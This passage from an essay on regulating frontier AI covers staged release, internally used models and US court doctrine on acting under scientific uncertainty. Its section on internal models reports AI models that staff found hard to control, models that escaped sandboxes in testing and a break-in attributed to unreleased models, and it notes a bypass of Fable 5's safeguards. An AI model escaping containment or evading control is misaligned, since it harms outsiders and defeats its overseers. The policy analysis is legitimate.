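By then, people outside the programme had complained. Starling Insights' *Banks Scramble to Access Mythos AI* (2026) says that in April five large American banks reportedly had access, while senior European banking and regulatory sources knew of no European bank that did. A British government adviser on AI called the position of UK banks a wake-up call. But Christian Sewing, the chief executive of Deutsche Bank, told journalists that everyone was trying to get access but limits were right for now, London South East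 reported. The lawyer Neil Chilson, whom Mowshowitz cites, objected that informal decisions by officials favour the well connected.

None of this proves favouritism. Amazon invests in Anthropic, but it also runs a large share of the world's computing, so any sensible list of defenders would include it. But the selection rule does favour large organisations. A regional hospital could be easier to attack than JPMorganChase and still fall far short of the rule's figure of 100 million people.

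A regulator could answer most of these complaints by publishing the criteria, taking applications and giving reasons for each refusal. If more organisations qualified than she could admit, she could choose among them by lottery. This would be fair and would also turn the first stage into a randomised trial. She could compare the admitted organisations with those still waiting by how many flaws they repaired and how many attacks they suffered.

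### Where staging fails

Conditional approval works only if the product can be withdrawn, so the expiry date and the conditions become unenforceable once a developer publishes a model's weights. Regulators should therefore decide on publication separately, after a period in which the model runs only on servers that someone can switch off. This would burden developers who publish weights and sell no online service, though they could pay another company to host the model for the first stage.

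Even a developer that keeps its weights private may have little time for a staged release. On June 2 Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. If that happened, the benefit of restricting Mythos would mostly disappear. OpenAI met the same objection in 2019 when it released its language model GPT-2 in stages. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quotes the engineer Chip Huyen, who doubted that the staged release was much use because others could easily reproduce the work, though she thought it might set a useful precedent.

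A few weeks of limited use may also miss rare harms. Suppose a fault causes serious damage once in every 100,000 weeks of use by one organisation. If 200 organisations used the model for four weeks, the chance of seeing a case would be about 0.8%. If a million organisations then adopted it, they would see about ten cases a week. The regulator could reduce this danger by admitting users in steps, perhaps 200, then 5,000, then 100,000, and pausing after each.

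Adding more trusted users won't reveal deliberate misuse, because the regulator has chosen people who are unlikely to attempt it. They may also be using a different version from the one the public will get. On June 2 Anthropic wrote that it did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level capabilities. It released Fable 5 a week later, so it can have learned little about the public version's safeguards from two months of Glasswing. Amazon reported a way around those safeguards two days after the release. The first stage should therefore include paid attackers who test the exact version planned for public release.

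Withdrawal also becomes harder as people come to rely on a product. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 only three days after releasing it. Even so, Mondaq reported that Legion, the legal technology company that sued over the order, alleged that its Canadian teams' loss of access had significantly hurt its business. A regulator could require the developer to keep the previous model running until the new one has full approval. If she then withdrew the new model, customers would lose only the improvement, so she would be less reluctant to withdraw it.

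### Models that never leave the company

A gate at release doesn't cover a model that the developer uses only internally. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it was heavily using "Model 2", which it had no plans to release, for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They told her that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. The sources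 are anonymous and Mills does not say how many employees share the fear, but an Anthropic spokesperson's reply that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" supports the main point.

Unreleased models have already done damage outside the companies that made them. Mills attributes the Hugging Face break-in to such models. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Meta also saw models escape their sandboxes during internal testing.

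A strict gate at release could make this problem worse. If approval is slow or uncertain, a developer can keep its best model in-house and sell what the model produces, such as software, drug designs or mathematical proofs. The public would have no direct access to the model, but the developer's own agents would keep working with whatever permissions it gave them. Several employees told Mills they fear that executives will put profit before safety, and no regulator would check the executives' decision.

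A regulator could base its requirements for internal models on how a company uses them, since requiring approval for every one would be unworkable. Anthropic, for example, says it routinely trains many exploratory versions it never intends to release. Running a model in a sealed sandbox would need no permission. Before letting thousands of copies write the company's code or reach the internet, the developer would have to notify the regulator, share its test results and agree on monitoring. The regulator would also need the power to order a pause, because a model with internet access can harm outsiders even if it hasn't been released.

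## When may a legislature restrict a technology without settling the science?

A developer would probably go to court to challenge a law that required approval, staged access or a pause for AI models, arguing that the evidence of danger was too weak. In the United States, that argument usually fails. Judges ask whether legislators could reasonably have believed the facts they relied on, and a real dispute among experts tends to show that they could. Judges defer much less to legislators when a law restricts speech, which matters for AI because language models produce text.

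### Debatable evidence is usually enough

During a smallpox outbreak in 1902, Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered its residents to get vaccinated. Henning Jacobson, a pastor, refused and received a $5 fine. He offered to prove that vaccination was ineffective and could be dangerous, and some doctors agreed with him. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the US Supreme Court upheld the fine because legislators may choose between competing medical theories. But a health law with no real connection to health would still be invalid, and the Court suggested that an adult whom the vaccine would seriously harm might be exempt.

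*Marshall v. United States* (1974) was about a law that offered some drug addicts treatment instead of prison but excluded anyone with two or more earlier felony convictions. Nobody knew with confidence which addicts would respond to treatment. The Court upheld the exclusion and said that legislators' options "must be especially broad" when the science is uncertain.

The plainest example is Minnesota's 1977 ban on selling milk in throwaway plastic containers, which still allowed paper cartons. Companies that sued brought strong evidence that shoppers would switch to the cartons, which would waste more energy and take up more landfill space. The trial judge found the evidence "in sharp conflict", sided with the companies and struck down the ban. In *Minnesota v. Clover Leaf Creamery Co* (1981), the Supreme Court reversed. The companies had to show that the legislature's facts "could not reasonably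 be conceived to be true", and they couldn't, because legislators had relied on a reputable study.

Rational-basis review puts the burden of proof on the challenger and sets a standard that challengers rarely meet, so a law can survive even if it will probably do more harm than good. It also lets legislators act on a small risk of a very large loss. If experts' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe range from 0.1% to 10%, a legislature could reasonably adopt a figure near the top.

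Minnesota senator Spear wanted to ban the plastic jug before companies invested in it and became hard to dislodge. The Court accepted this as a legitimate reason to act early. The same reasoning could support gating AI agents before hospitals and banks depend on them.

### False findings and admitted uncertainty

Nebraska banned one method of second-trimester abortion without an exception for the woman's health, though doctors disagreed about whether it was sometimes the safest method. The Supreme Court struck down the law in *Stenberg v. Carhart* (2000), partly because it took this disagreement as a sign of risk to patients. Congress passed a similar ban in 2003, and the Court upheld it five to four in *Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007), taking the disagreement as a reason to let legislators decide. The medical dispute was much the same in both cases, but the Court changed its view of which side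 should lose if the dispute remained unresolved.

To justify the 2003 act, Congress had written factual findings into it, including that no medical school taught the method and that doctors agreed it was never medically necessary. Evidence at trial contradicted both findings, as the majority admitted. The majority called "uncritical deference" to the findings inappropriate and said that courts have their own duty to review facts when constitutional rights are at stake. It still upheld the ban because the evidence was uncertain, and that uncertainty was enough to defeat a challenge to the whole law. The Court left room for later lawsuits about particular medical conditions.

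A good defence of deference is that somebody has to decide while the experts disagree, and voters can remove legislators but not federal judges. This is better than the common defence that legislators are better than judges at gathering facts, which Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's dissent gives reasons to doubt in this case. One trial judge had heard more evidence than Congress heard in eight years, and none of the six doctors who testified to Congress had ever performed the procedure. The Cato Institute's brief had asked the Court to take a "hard look" at any congressional finding that affects a fundamental right.

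The Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, so *Carhart* now matters less for abortion law. But the Court's warning in that case about false findings still applies to other rights, including free speech.

In 2023, Tennessee legislators barred doctors from giving minors puberty blockers or hormones to treat gender dysphoria, finding that many of the treatments were experimental and lacked high-quality long-term studies. In *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law 6–3 and wrote that the ban "responds directly to" uncertainty about the treatments. It also cited a review for England's health service that called the evidence "remarkably weak".

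England's response to that review was narrower than Tennessee's. It stopped giving puberty blockers to new patients under 18 except in research, and set up a process to review hormone referrals for patients under 16. The same uncertainty could have justified a milder law, but rational-basis review doesn't require legislators to choose the mildest measure that would work. The old chemicals law did require the Environmental Protection Agency to do so, which is why the agency lost most of its asbestos ban.

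The three dissenters in *Skrmetti* thought the law classified people by sex and would have made Tennessee justify it with stronger evidence. The case depended mainly on the level of review, because once the majority chose the lowest level, the plaintiffs had little chance of winning on the medical evidence.

Justice Clarence Thomas, who agreed with the majority, added that experts have no authority to override elected legislators. He blamed deference to experts for the Court's 1927 decision in *Buck v. Bell*, which upheld forced sterilisation. But the Court also deferred to Virginia's legislature in that case, citing *Jacobson* in support, so *Buck* is a warning against trusting either experts or legislatures too much.

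For AI, Congress would be wise to make findings that the evidence supports. A finding that experts agree that language models help novices make biological weapons would be easy to attack, because the trial with 153 novices found no significant difference. Congress could accurately say that the trial was too small to rule out a doubling of the odds of success.

### Moratoria as gates

A legislature can restrict a technology itself by imposing a moratorium. In 1976 California barred new nuclear power plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a demonstrated way to dispose of high-level waste. Two utilities sued, arguing that federal law pre-empted the ban. Under pre-emption, federal law overrides state law in areas Congress has reserved for itself, which included the radiation safety of nuclear plants.

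In *Pacific Gas & Electric* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld California's moratorium on new nuclear plants without deciding whether their waste was dangerous or could be disposed of safely. The Court agreed that California couldn't ban plants because of radiation, but states could still regulate the economics of electricity. California said its concern was economic, since a plant with nowhere to send its waste might have to shut down at great cost to customers. The Court accepted that stated purpose without looking for a hidden one.

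In *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's ban on uranium mining by six votes to three, without ruling on whether the mining is safe. A company that owned the rights to the largest known uranium deposit in the country had argued that legislators' real worry was radiation from processing the ore and storing the waste, both of which federal law covers. Three of the six justices in the majority refused to investigate the legislators' motives. The other three thought it was enough that federal law leaves mining on private land to the states.

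California's moratorium ends when a commission makes a specified finding, while Virginia's ends only when the legislature creates a permit system. In both states the ban stays in place by default, and it can last much longer than intended. More than forty years after the California case, the United States still has no permanent storage site for waste from commercial reactors.

A moratorium on AI models "until they are safe" could last indefinitely, because nobody has agreed what would count as safe. Legislators could make this less likely by naming the test result that would end the moratorium and adding an expiry date. If the moratorium expired after a year, for example, and the test still didn't exist, they would have to vote again to extend it and defend the ban to people who had lost the benefits of the models.

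A state moratorium on frontier models would face little pre-emption trouble today, because Congress has no law on frontier models that it could conflict with. If Congress reserved catastrophic risk for itself, a state might cite electricity prices or fraud as its reason instead, and *Pacific Gas & Electric* would support that argument. The state would also have to show that the moratorium did not burden interstate commerce too heavily. Minnesota passed that test in *Clover Leaf* because dairies could keep selling milk there in other containers. A developer has no comparable alternative if a state bans the model itself, and may find it hard to cut off only that state's users.

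### When a law restricts speech

Rational-basis review covers most economic, health and safety laws, but courts are stricter with laws that burden speech protected by the First Amendment. They apply intermediate scrutiny when the burden is unrelated to the speech's content. Such a law must serve an important public purpose without burdening much more speech than necessary. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that targets speech because of its content, which means the law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. Under both standards, the government has to justify the restriction.

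In 1992 Congress required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations, predicting that many stations would otherwise lose viewers and advertising. The companies objected that the law took away their choice of channels. In 1994 the Supreme Court found the evidence inadequate and sent the case back, and the parties spent 18 months gathering more. The Court upheld the law by five votes to four in *Turner II* (1997). Although the experts still disagreed, the Court held that Congress had drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence and didn't have to wait for stations to fail.

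California relied on the first *Turner* decision to defend a ban on selling violent video games to minors, but lost. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants* (2011), the Court applied strict scrutiny because the law targeted the games' content. Most of the state's studies showed only a correlation between violent games and aggression, not that the games caused it. The effects were also small, and one researcher had found similar effects from cartoons. The Court wrote that California bore the risk of uncertainty, so "ambiguous proof will not suffice." Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, found enough support in the studies and would have deferred to the legislature where experts disagreed.

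Courts have accepted predictions about national security more readily. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or lose the American companies that distributed and hosted it. Congress feared that China would use data on 170 million Americans for spying or blackmail, and TikTok replied that China was unlikely to demand the data. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). It assumed that the law burdened speech, but applied only intermediate scrutiny because collecting data is unrelated to the content of videos. It also gave substantial weight to the government's prediction. President Trump then postponed enforcement several times, which is hard to reconcile with an urgent threat.

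| Level of review | Typical law | What happens if experts disagree | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | Product ban or safety rule | The law normally survives | *Clover Leaf*, *Skrmetti* |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Burden on speech unrelated to its content | The law can survive if substantial evidence supports the prediction | *Turner II*, *TikTok* |
| Strict scrutiny | Restriction on speech because of its content | The government usually loses | *Brown* |

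*TikTok* does not permit every AI restriction that is labeled a security measure. The Court stressed that its ruling was narrow, and it relied only on the public evidence, although the government had also filed classified material. If Commerce defended a suspension like that of Fable 5 with only a secret report, a court could not decide the case on public evidence alone, as the Court did in *TikTok*.

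### Is a model speech?

The case for treating a model's output as speech starts with the rights of the people who read it. In *AI + 1A*, written for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), for example, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people return a postcard before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. Barthold reasons that if people have a right to receive foreign propaganda, they should also have a right to receive a chatbot's answers.

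He also relies on *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Court overturned a bookseller's conviction for having an obscene book in his shop. The law punished sellers even if they didn't know what a book contained, so they would have stocked only books they had checked, and customers would have lost access to lawful books. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, makes a similar argument about AI rules that push developers to suppress lawful output. The Fable 5 episode supports this argument, because the classifier Anthropic added before the model's return blocked more harmless coding requests.

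In his other main argument, Barthold compares a developer's choices to a newspaper editor's. Anthropic or OpenAI, for example, chooses the training data, the model's goals and its safeguards. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) supports the comparison, since the Court treated social media companies' choices about which posts to show as expression. But a developer cannot read a model's answers in advance the way an editor can read an article before printing it. Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in *Moody* that First Amendment protection might weaken if a company leaves choices about content to AI. Barthold considers this view legally wrong and unworkable.

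At least one federal judge has also been sceptical that a chatbot's output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her son's suicide. The judge rejected the company's First Amendment argument for dismissing the case because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. The case later settled, so no higher court ruled on the question.

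In *Securing the Weights*, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) argue that weights are mainly functional numbers for a machine to read and that people don't use them to communicate. On this view, publishing weights is conduct, like shipping a machine, even though readers may have a right to the text a model produces.

The distinction is useful but doesn't settle the question, because blocking the weights also blocks everything the model would have written. A printing press is also a machine, and in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the paper and ink newspapers used.

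Lower courts have faced a similar problem with software. In *Bernstein* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that encryption source code was speech because cryptographers use it to exchange ideas, and that requiring a licence to export it was unconstitutional. The full court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so it isn't binding. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code can be speech but applied intermediate scrutiny to a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did.

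The reasoning in *Corley* probably suits AI best. Breaking into a server is an act, even when a model does it by writing code, and a rule against break-ins needn't depend on any idea the model expresses. A rule against answering questions about pathogens looks much more like a restriction on content. Courts might still uphold it, since preventing mass deaths is a compelling purpose, but the government would need better evidence than California had about video games. This gives Congress another reason to begin with cyber capabilities.

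After the Fable 5 suspension, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called First Amendment questions the most important in AI law. Mowshowitz quotes him in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, where Ball also asks who outside the laboratories could sue. The man who won *Lamont* was a reader who wanted his magazine, which suggests that a company that lost access to a model could make a similar claim.

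### Permission before publication

If a model is speech, an approval law looks like a prior restraint, meaning a government ban on speech before anyone has heard it. Courts distrust prior restraints more than punishment afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. An official who could show only a 4% chance of an attack would not meet that standard.

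Licensing of speech is sometimes lawful if it has safeguards. Ronald Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to Maryland's censors, who admitted that they would have approved it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction and set out what a film licensing system needs:

1. The censor must prove that the law may ban the film.
2. Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either license the film or go to court.
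3. Any ban before the court rules must be as brief as possible, and the court must decide promptly.

A gate modelled on the drug law of 1962 would fail all of these requirements. The developer would carry the burden of proof and have to start the lawsuit, and the model could stay off the market indefinitely. Even a reasonably quick review might be too slow. In 1968 the Court rejected a Chicago film censorship system that gave censors 50 to 57 days before they had to go to court. One bill now in Congress would give the National Security Agency up to 60 days to review a model. The government could reply that a frontier model takes longer to examine than a film.

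The *Freedman* safeguards don't apply to every permit, however. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court upheld a permit rule for large events in parks without requiring officials to go to court, because the rule didn't depend on what people planned to say. The Court still required clear grounds for refusal and a chance for court review. If judges saw an AI gate as a similar safety rule, Congress could put more of the burden on the developer, but it would still need to limit officials' discretion. A power to refuse any model "contrary to the public interest" would let an official punish a company for its chatbot's politics, the kind of retaliation the Cato Institute fears.

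Congress could also write a law that would have a good chance of being upheld under either approach. The law could cover only models that find exploitable software flaws that public tools can't. The agency could block such a model for 30 days after receiving the full test results. To block it for longer, the agency would have to sue by day 30, and a judge would have to rule within another 14 days. The longest delay without a court's approval would be 44 days, which would cost about $3.6 billion in lost benefits for a model worth $30 billion over a year.

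Such a law should also not require officials to prove that an attack is more likely than not, because they would then lose almost every case about a rare catastrophe. Congress could instead decide in the statute that a particular capability is too dangerous to release without safeguards, and require officials to prove only that the model has the capability and that the safeguards fail. Testers can produce evidence on both within weeks. A court might still review Congress's judgement about the danger, but it would have a public record to examine, as in *Turner II*.

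A court order against open weights is useful only if it comes before publication. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published a letter containing much of the same information.

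## How closely do US courts check an agency's reading of conflicting studies?

Congress rarely decides individual cases, so if it passed a law on frontier models, it would probably let an agency decide which models to refuse. A developer could then ask a court to overturn a refusal. Courts check an agency's decisions more closely than a legislature's. A legislature needs only facts that someone could reasonably believe, while an agency must explain its decision with evidence it had at the time. When two studies conflict, the judge decides whether the agency had a sensible reason for relying on one of them, not which study is right.

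### What a judge checks

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 tells courts to set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. Arbitrary-and-capricious review has roughly five steps:

1. Authority: Did Congress give the agency this power? The judge answers this question herself. Bolinder (2026) argues that a court must settle it before looking at the agency's reasoning at all.
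2. Record: The judge normally reads only the administrative record, which contains the documents and reasons the agency had when it decided. Neither side can win with a study that came out later.
3. Evidence: Did the agency consider the important evidence, including the evidence against it? Did it ignore factors that Congress didn't want it to consider?
4. Explanation: Does the decision follow rationally from the evidence?
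5. Remedy: If the agency fails, the judge usually sends the decision back. She can't supply a better reason on the agency's behalf, but the agency may reach the same result again with a better explanation.

An AI regulator could lose at the first step, before a court considers the science. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that an agency would need a new law before it could require approval of models. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency controls something of great economic and political importance. The Fable 5 suspension would largely have avoided these steps, because Congress has limited court review of export controls.

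### Lead in petrol

Oil companies had added lead to petrol since 1923 to make engines run better. In 1973 the EPA ordered them to reduce it in stages over five years. The Clean Air Act allowed the agency to restrict any additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health. The companies accepted that large amounts of lead are poisonous and that cars put out about 90% of the lead in the air. But they and the EPA disagreed about how much of the lead in people's blood came from the air, because people also got lead from food, and some children ate flakes of old paint.

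The companies relied on the Seven Cities Study, in which very few adults had blood lead above the EPA's warning level of 40 micrograms per 100 grams. The EPA thought the study had serious flaws and relied instead on studies of police officers, postal workers and car-park attendants, who breathe street air all day. The companies replied that such people weren't typical.

The EPA also made a calculation. An adult absorbs up to about 30 micrograms of lead a day from food. In parts of several large cities, each cubic metre of air contained 5 micrograms. Someone who breathes 20 cubic metres a day and absorbs 30% of the lead in it takes in another 30 micrograms:

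20 × 5 × 0.30 = 30

That makes 60 micrograms a day, the same amount that had raised one volunteer's blood to the warning level in an older experiment. A result from one volunteer is weak evidence, but two laboratory experiments that accounted for diet gave similar results.

In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the rule five to four. The companies had argued that the EPA needed proof of actual, or at least probable, harm. The majority held that danger depends on both probability and severity, so a smaller chance of a greater harm can be enough. It also accepted the agency's choice of studies. Heavily exposed workers can give an early warning for everyone else, and a study that can't control for diet is more likely to miss a real effect than to find a false one.

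The judges let the EPA rely on the combined "inconclusive but suggestive results of numerous studies" rather than a single decisive study. The record ran to more than 10,000 pages, and the majority said that, on the same evidence, it might well have upheld a decision not to regulate lead.

The case also involved a version of the argument about marginal risk. A panel of the same court had struck down the rule a year earlier. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), the panel wanted proof that cars added a measurable amount of lead to people's bodies and that this amount caused a significant health hazard. The full court thought requiring such proof would make regulation impossible. If food and air each contributed 30 micrograms of lead to someone's blood, neither amount would be dangerous alone, but the total of 60 would be.

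An AI agency could use the same reasoning against a developer who says that each new model adds only a little to the danger. Taking lead out of petrol reduced the total danger, but refusing one model might not if attackers can use a rival's model instead.

### Asbestos in Lake Superior

The Reserve Mining Company dumped about 67,000 tons of waste rock a day into Lake Superior, where Duluth got its drinking water. Some of the rock contained fibres similar to a type of asbestos. Workers who breathe asbestos have higher rates of cancer, but nobody knew whether drinking it was dangerous. The federal government and three states sued, so *Reserve Mining* was a trial with live witnesses, not a review of an agency's decision.

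The trial lasted 139 days, and the judge appointed his own experts. They examined tissue from recently deceased people who had drunk Duluth's water for at least 15 years, and found virtually no fibres from Reserve's waste. Irving Selikoff, the main medical witness against the company, had said beforehand that such a result would mean there was no danger so far. Afterwards, the governments argued that the samples were too small to be conclusive. Rat studies also conflicted on whether fibres could pass through the gut wall.

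Two experts tried to compare the exposure of Duluth's residents with that of asbestos workers. One calculated that a resident who drank the water for 18 years would swallow about two-thirds as many fibres as a worker did in four years, but he assumed twice the concentration that the judge later found. The company's expert calculated that a person would have to drink water containing several hundred million fibres per litre for 60 years to match a worker's exposure.

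The trial judge ordered the plant to stop at once, but the Eighth Circuit changed that order in *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975). The appeals judges could not say that harm was more likely than not, but they found a "reasonable medical concern." They told the company to end the pollution on reasonable terms and gave it time to move its dumping to land. The plant produced 12% of the country's iron ore, according to Resources' *Compromise on Taconite*, so an immediate shutdown would have been costly.

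The tissue study was too weak to prove that the water was safe, but it counted against treating the danger as an emergency. An AI regulator with similarly mixed evidence might have a good case for ordering better safeguards within two months but a weak case for shutting a model down immediately.

### Benzene and significant risk

In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Researchers had linked benzene to leukaemia, mostly at much higher exposures. A study of two Ohio factories found at least five times the expected number of leukaemia cases, but the researchers' report to OSHA wrongly put most exposures there between zero and 15 parts per million.

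OSHA hadn't tried to show that the old limit of 10 parts per million was dangerous. Its general policy was to presume that no level of a carcinogen is safe, and to set the limit as low as industry could manage. It asked the public whether 1 part per million was feasible, but not whether the old limit posed a significant risk.

In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the *Benzene* case, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new benzene limit by five votes to four, though no opinion had a majority. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the plurality, the largest group of justices on the winning side. The law allowed OSHA to set standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe workplaces, and Stevens reasoned that a workplace can be safe without being free of risk. OSHA therefore had to find a significant risk before it could set a standard.

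Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be a significant risk. But if regularly breathing petrol vapour that was 2% benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and act on it. The second risk is a million times larger than the first, and he left the agency to decide where between them a risk becomes significant.

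An industry witness had estimated that exposures at the time would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that comes to up to 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000, which is much closer to the risk Stevens called significant than to the one he called insignificant. OSHA might have won if it had accepted the industry's figure and explained why that risk was too high.

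Stevens also put the burden on the agency to prove that a significant risk was more likely than not, which is easier than proving that harm is more likely than not. An official might be fairly sure that a model creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disastrous attack, and a chance that small could still be significant. The plurality added that OSHA didn't need scientific certainty and could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. Only three justices joined this part of the opinion, but OSHA has since used one in a thousand as a rough guide to significant risk.

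The *Benzene* and *Ethyl* decisions can be reconciled because the EPA had studied the evidence on lead and found a significant risk in *Ethyl*, while OSHA had used a general policy in place of a finding in *Benzene*. Suggestive studies can support a finding of significant risk, but an agency can't assume the worst unless Congress has put the burden of proof on the company, as Stevens noted it had done for some toxic substances.

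The significant-risk test can favour either side. OSHA later assessed the risk from benzene properly and adopted the same limit of 1 part per million in 1987. But in 1985 the labor secretary found too little evidence of a significant risk from dust in cottonseed oil mills. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, all the medical experts agreed that the dust had some biological effect and recommended monitoring the workers' health.

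The lower court in the *Benzene* case also held that OSHA should have obtained the results of a simple test before banning skin contact with benzene. Old studies disagreed about whether benzene passes through skin, and an expert had testified that the test would settle the question. The Supreme Court didn't rule on this point, but the same requirement would be sensible for an AI regulator who could repeat a disputed cyber test within days.

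### Predictions, reasons and rival experts

Judges defer most when an agency has to predict something that nobody can yet measure. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court voted 8–0 to uphold the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's instruction that its licensing boards assume buried nuclear waste would never leak. Critics had pointed out that water might get into the burial site after an earthquake, a meteor strike or careless digging.

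The Court gave three reasons. The commission had made the assumption for a limited purpose, not to choose a burial site. It had balanced the assumption with a pessimistic one that all the radioactive gases in the fuel would escape before anyone sealed the site. It was also making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where a court must generally be "at its most deferential".

The commission had openly discussed how its assumption could be wrong, which made the decision easier to defend. Its prediction that the country would find a good burial site was reasonable, but the country still hasn't found one.

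Eighteen days later, in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Court showed what an agency can't leave out. A 1977 rule required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts. By 1981 carmakers planned to install automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and passengers could easily and permanently detach most of those belts. The highway safety agency decided the rule would cost about $1 billion and might save few lives, so it cancelled the whole rule.

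In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Assn. v. State Farm*, all nine justices agreed that the agency had never explained why it didn't simply require airbags. Even if the agency was right about the belts, they held, that was no reason to give up on airbags. The justices split five to four on the belts, and Justice William Rehnquist wrote in a separate opinion that the agency had said enough about them.

Under *State Farm*, a decision is normally arbitrary if the agency:

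- relied on factors that Congress didn't intend it to consider;
- entirely failed to consider an important part of the problem;
- gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence; or
- reached a conclusion too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of opinion.

Pierce (2026) calls this a demanding version of the duty to give reasons. The duty applies equally when an agency removes a restriction, so an AI regulator would have to explain cancelling a testing requirement just as she would have to explain a refusal.

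In *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), experts disagreed about the effects of a dam that the Army Corps of Engineers was building on Elk Creek in Oregon. The dam's opponents produced a memo from state wildlife officials suggesting that the dam would harm fishing downstream, and a federal soil survey suggesting that the water would be muddier than the Corps had predicted. The Corps consulted its own experts, who thought the new information didn't justify another environmental study.

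The Supreme Court sided with the Corps. AASHTO's *Case Law Details*, a guide from an association of highway officials, records that an agency may rely on the "reasonable opinions of its own qualified experts" even if a court might find the other side more persuasive.

*Marsh* helps an agency only if its own experts support the decision. According to Anthropic, CAISI's testers thought highly of Fable 5's safeguards. If so, Commerce could hardly have cited *Marsh* to defend the June suspension. It would have had to explain why it disagreed with its own testers.

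### What has changed since 2024?

In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overturned *Chevron* (1984), which had required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges now decide for themselves what a law means, though they must still respect any discretion that Congress has given the agency. The ruling did not end judges' deference to agencies on questions of fact.

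The change would affect a case like *Ethyl*, in which judges in 1976 gave "great deference" to the EPA's view that "will endanger" meant a significant risk of harm. Today judges would interpret those words themselves and defer to the EPA only on whether lead posed such a risk. If Congress wrote an AI law about "material" risks without defining the word, judges would probably decide what it meant.

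*Ohio v. EPA* (2024) was about an EPA plan to limit air pollution that drifts across state lines. The plan was designed for 23 states, but courts had put its basis on hold in 12 of them. Commenters on the proposal had warned that the limits might no longer make sense if some states dropped out. The EPA replied that the plan could continue without them, but the Court thought the agency hadn't explained why the same limits would still be right. The justices voted 5–4 to suspend the plan while the lawsuit continued.

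Justice Barrett, dissenting, doubted that the EPA's method depended on the number of states, and the majority didn't find that it did. The majority still stopped a large programme, at least temporarily, over one inadequately answered objection, though nobody had shown that the programme's science was wrong.

In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), by contrast, the Supreme Court sided with the agency. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah, after an environmental study of more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit wanted more analysis of the extra drilling and refining that the railway might cause. The Supreme Court reversed 8–0 and told judges to give agencies substantial deference on the scope of such studies.

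*Seven County*, *Baltimore Gas* and *Marsh* all involved a law that requires agencies to study environmental effects but doesn't forbid harmful projects. In each case, deference helped a project go ahead. These decisions would help an agency that approved an AI model after a careful study. They are weaker support for a refusal, because a law that lets officials ban a product usually requires them to make a finding about its danger, which a court would check.

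The closest precedent for refusing to approve an AI model is *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025). A company that wants to sell a new e-cigarette must show that selling it is "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA weighs the adults who might give up smoking against the teenagers who might start vaping. It refused to license fruit- and dessert-flavoured liquids because the makers lacked good evidence that these were better than tobacco-flavoured ones at helping adults quit smoking.

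The companies complained that the FDA had changed the rules by first telling them they might not need long-term studies, then refusing their products for lack of strong evidence. A federal appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside because the FDA had never promised in its early guidance that weaker evidence would be enough.

The FDA may have made one mistake. It had said that plans for keeping the products away from teenagers were critical, but it turned the companies down without looking at their plans. The justices sent the case back for the lower court to consider whether this error mattered.

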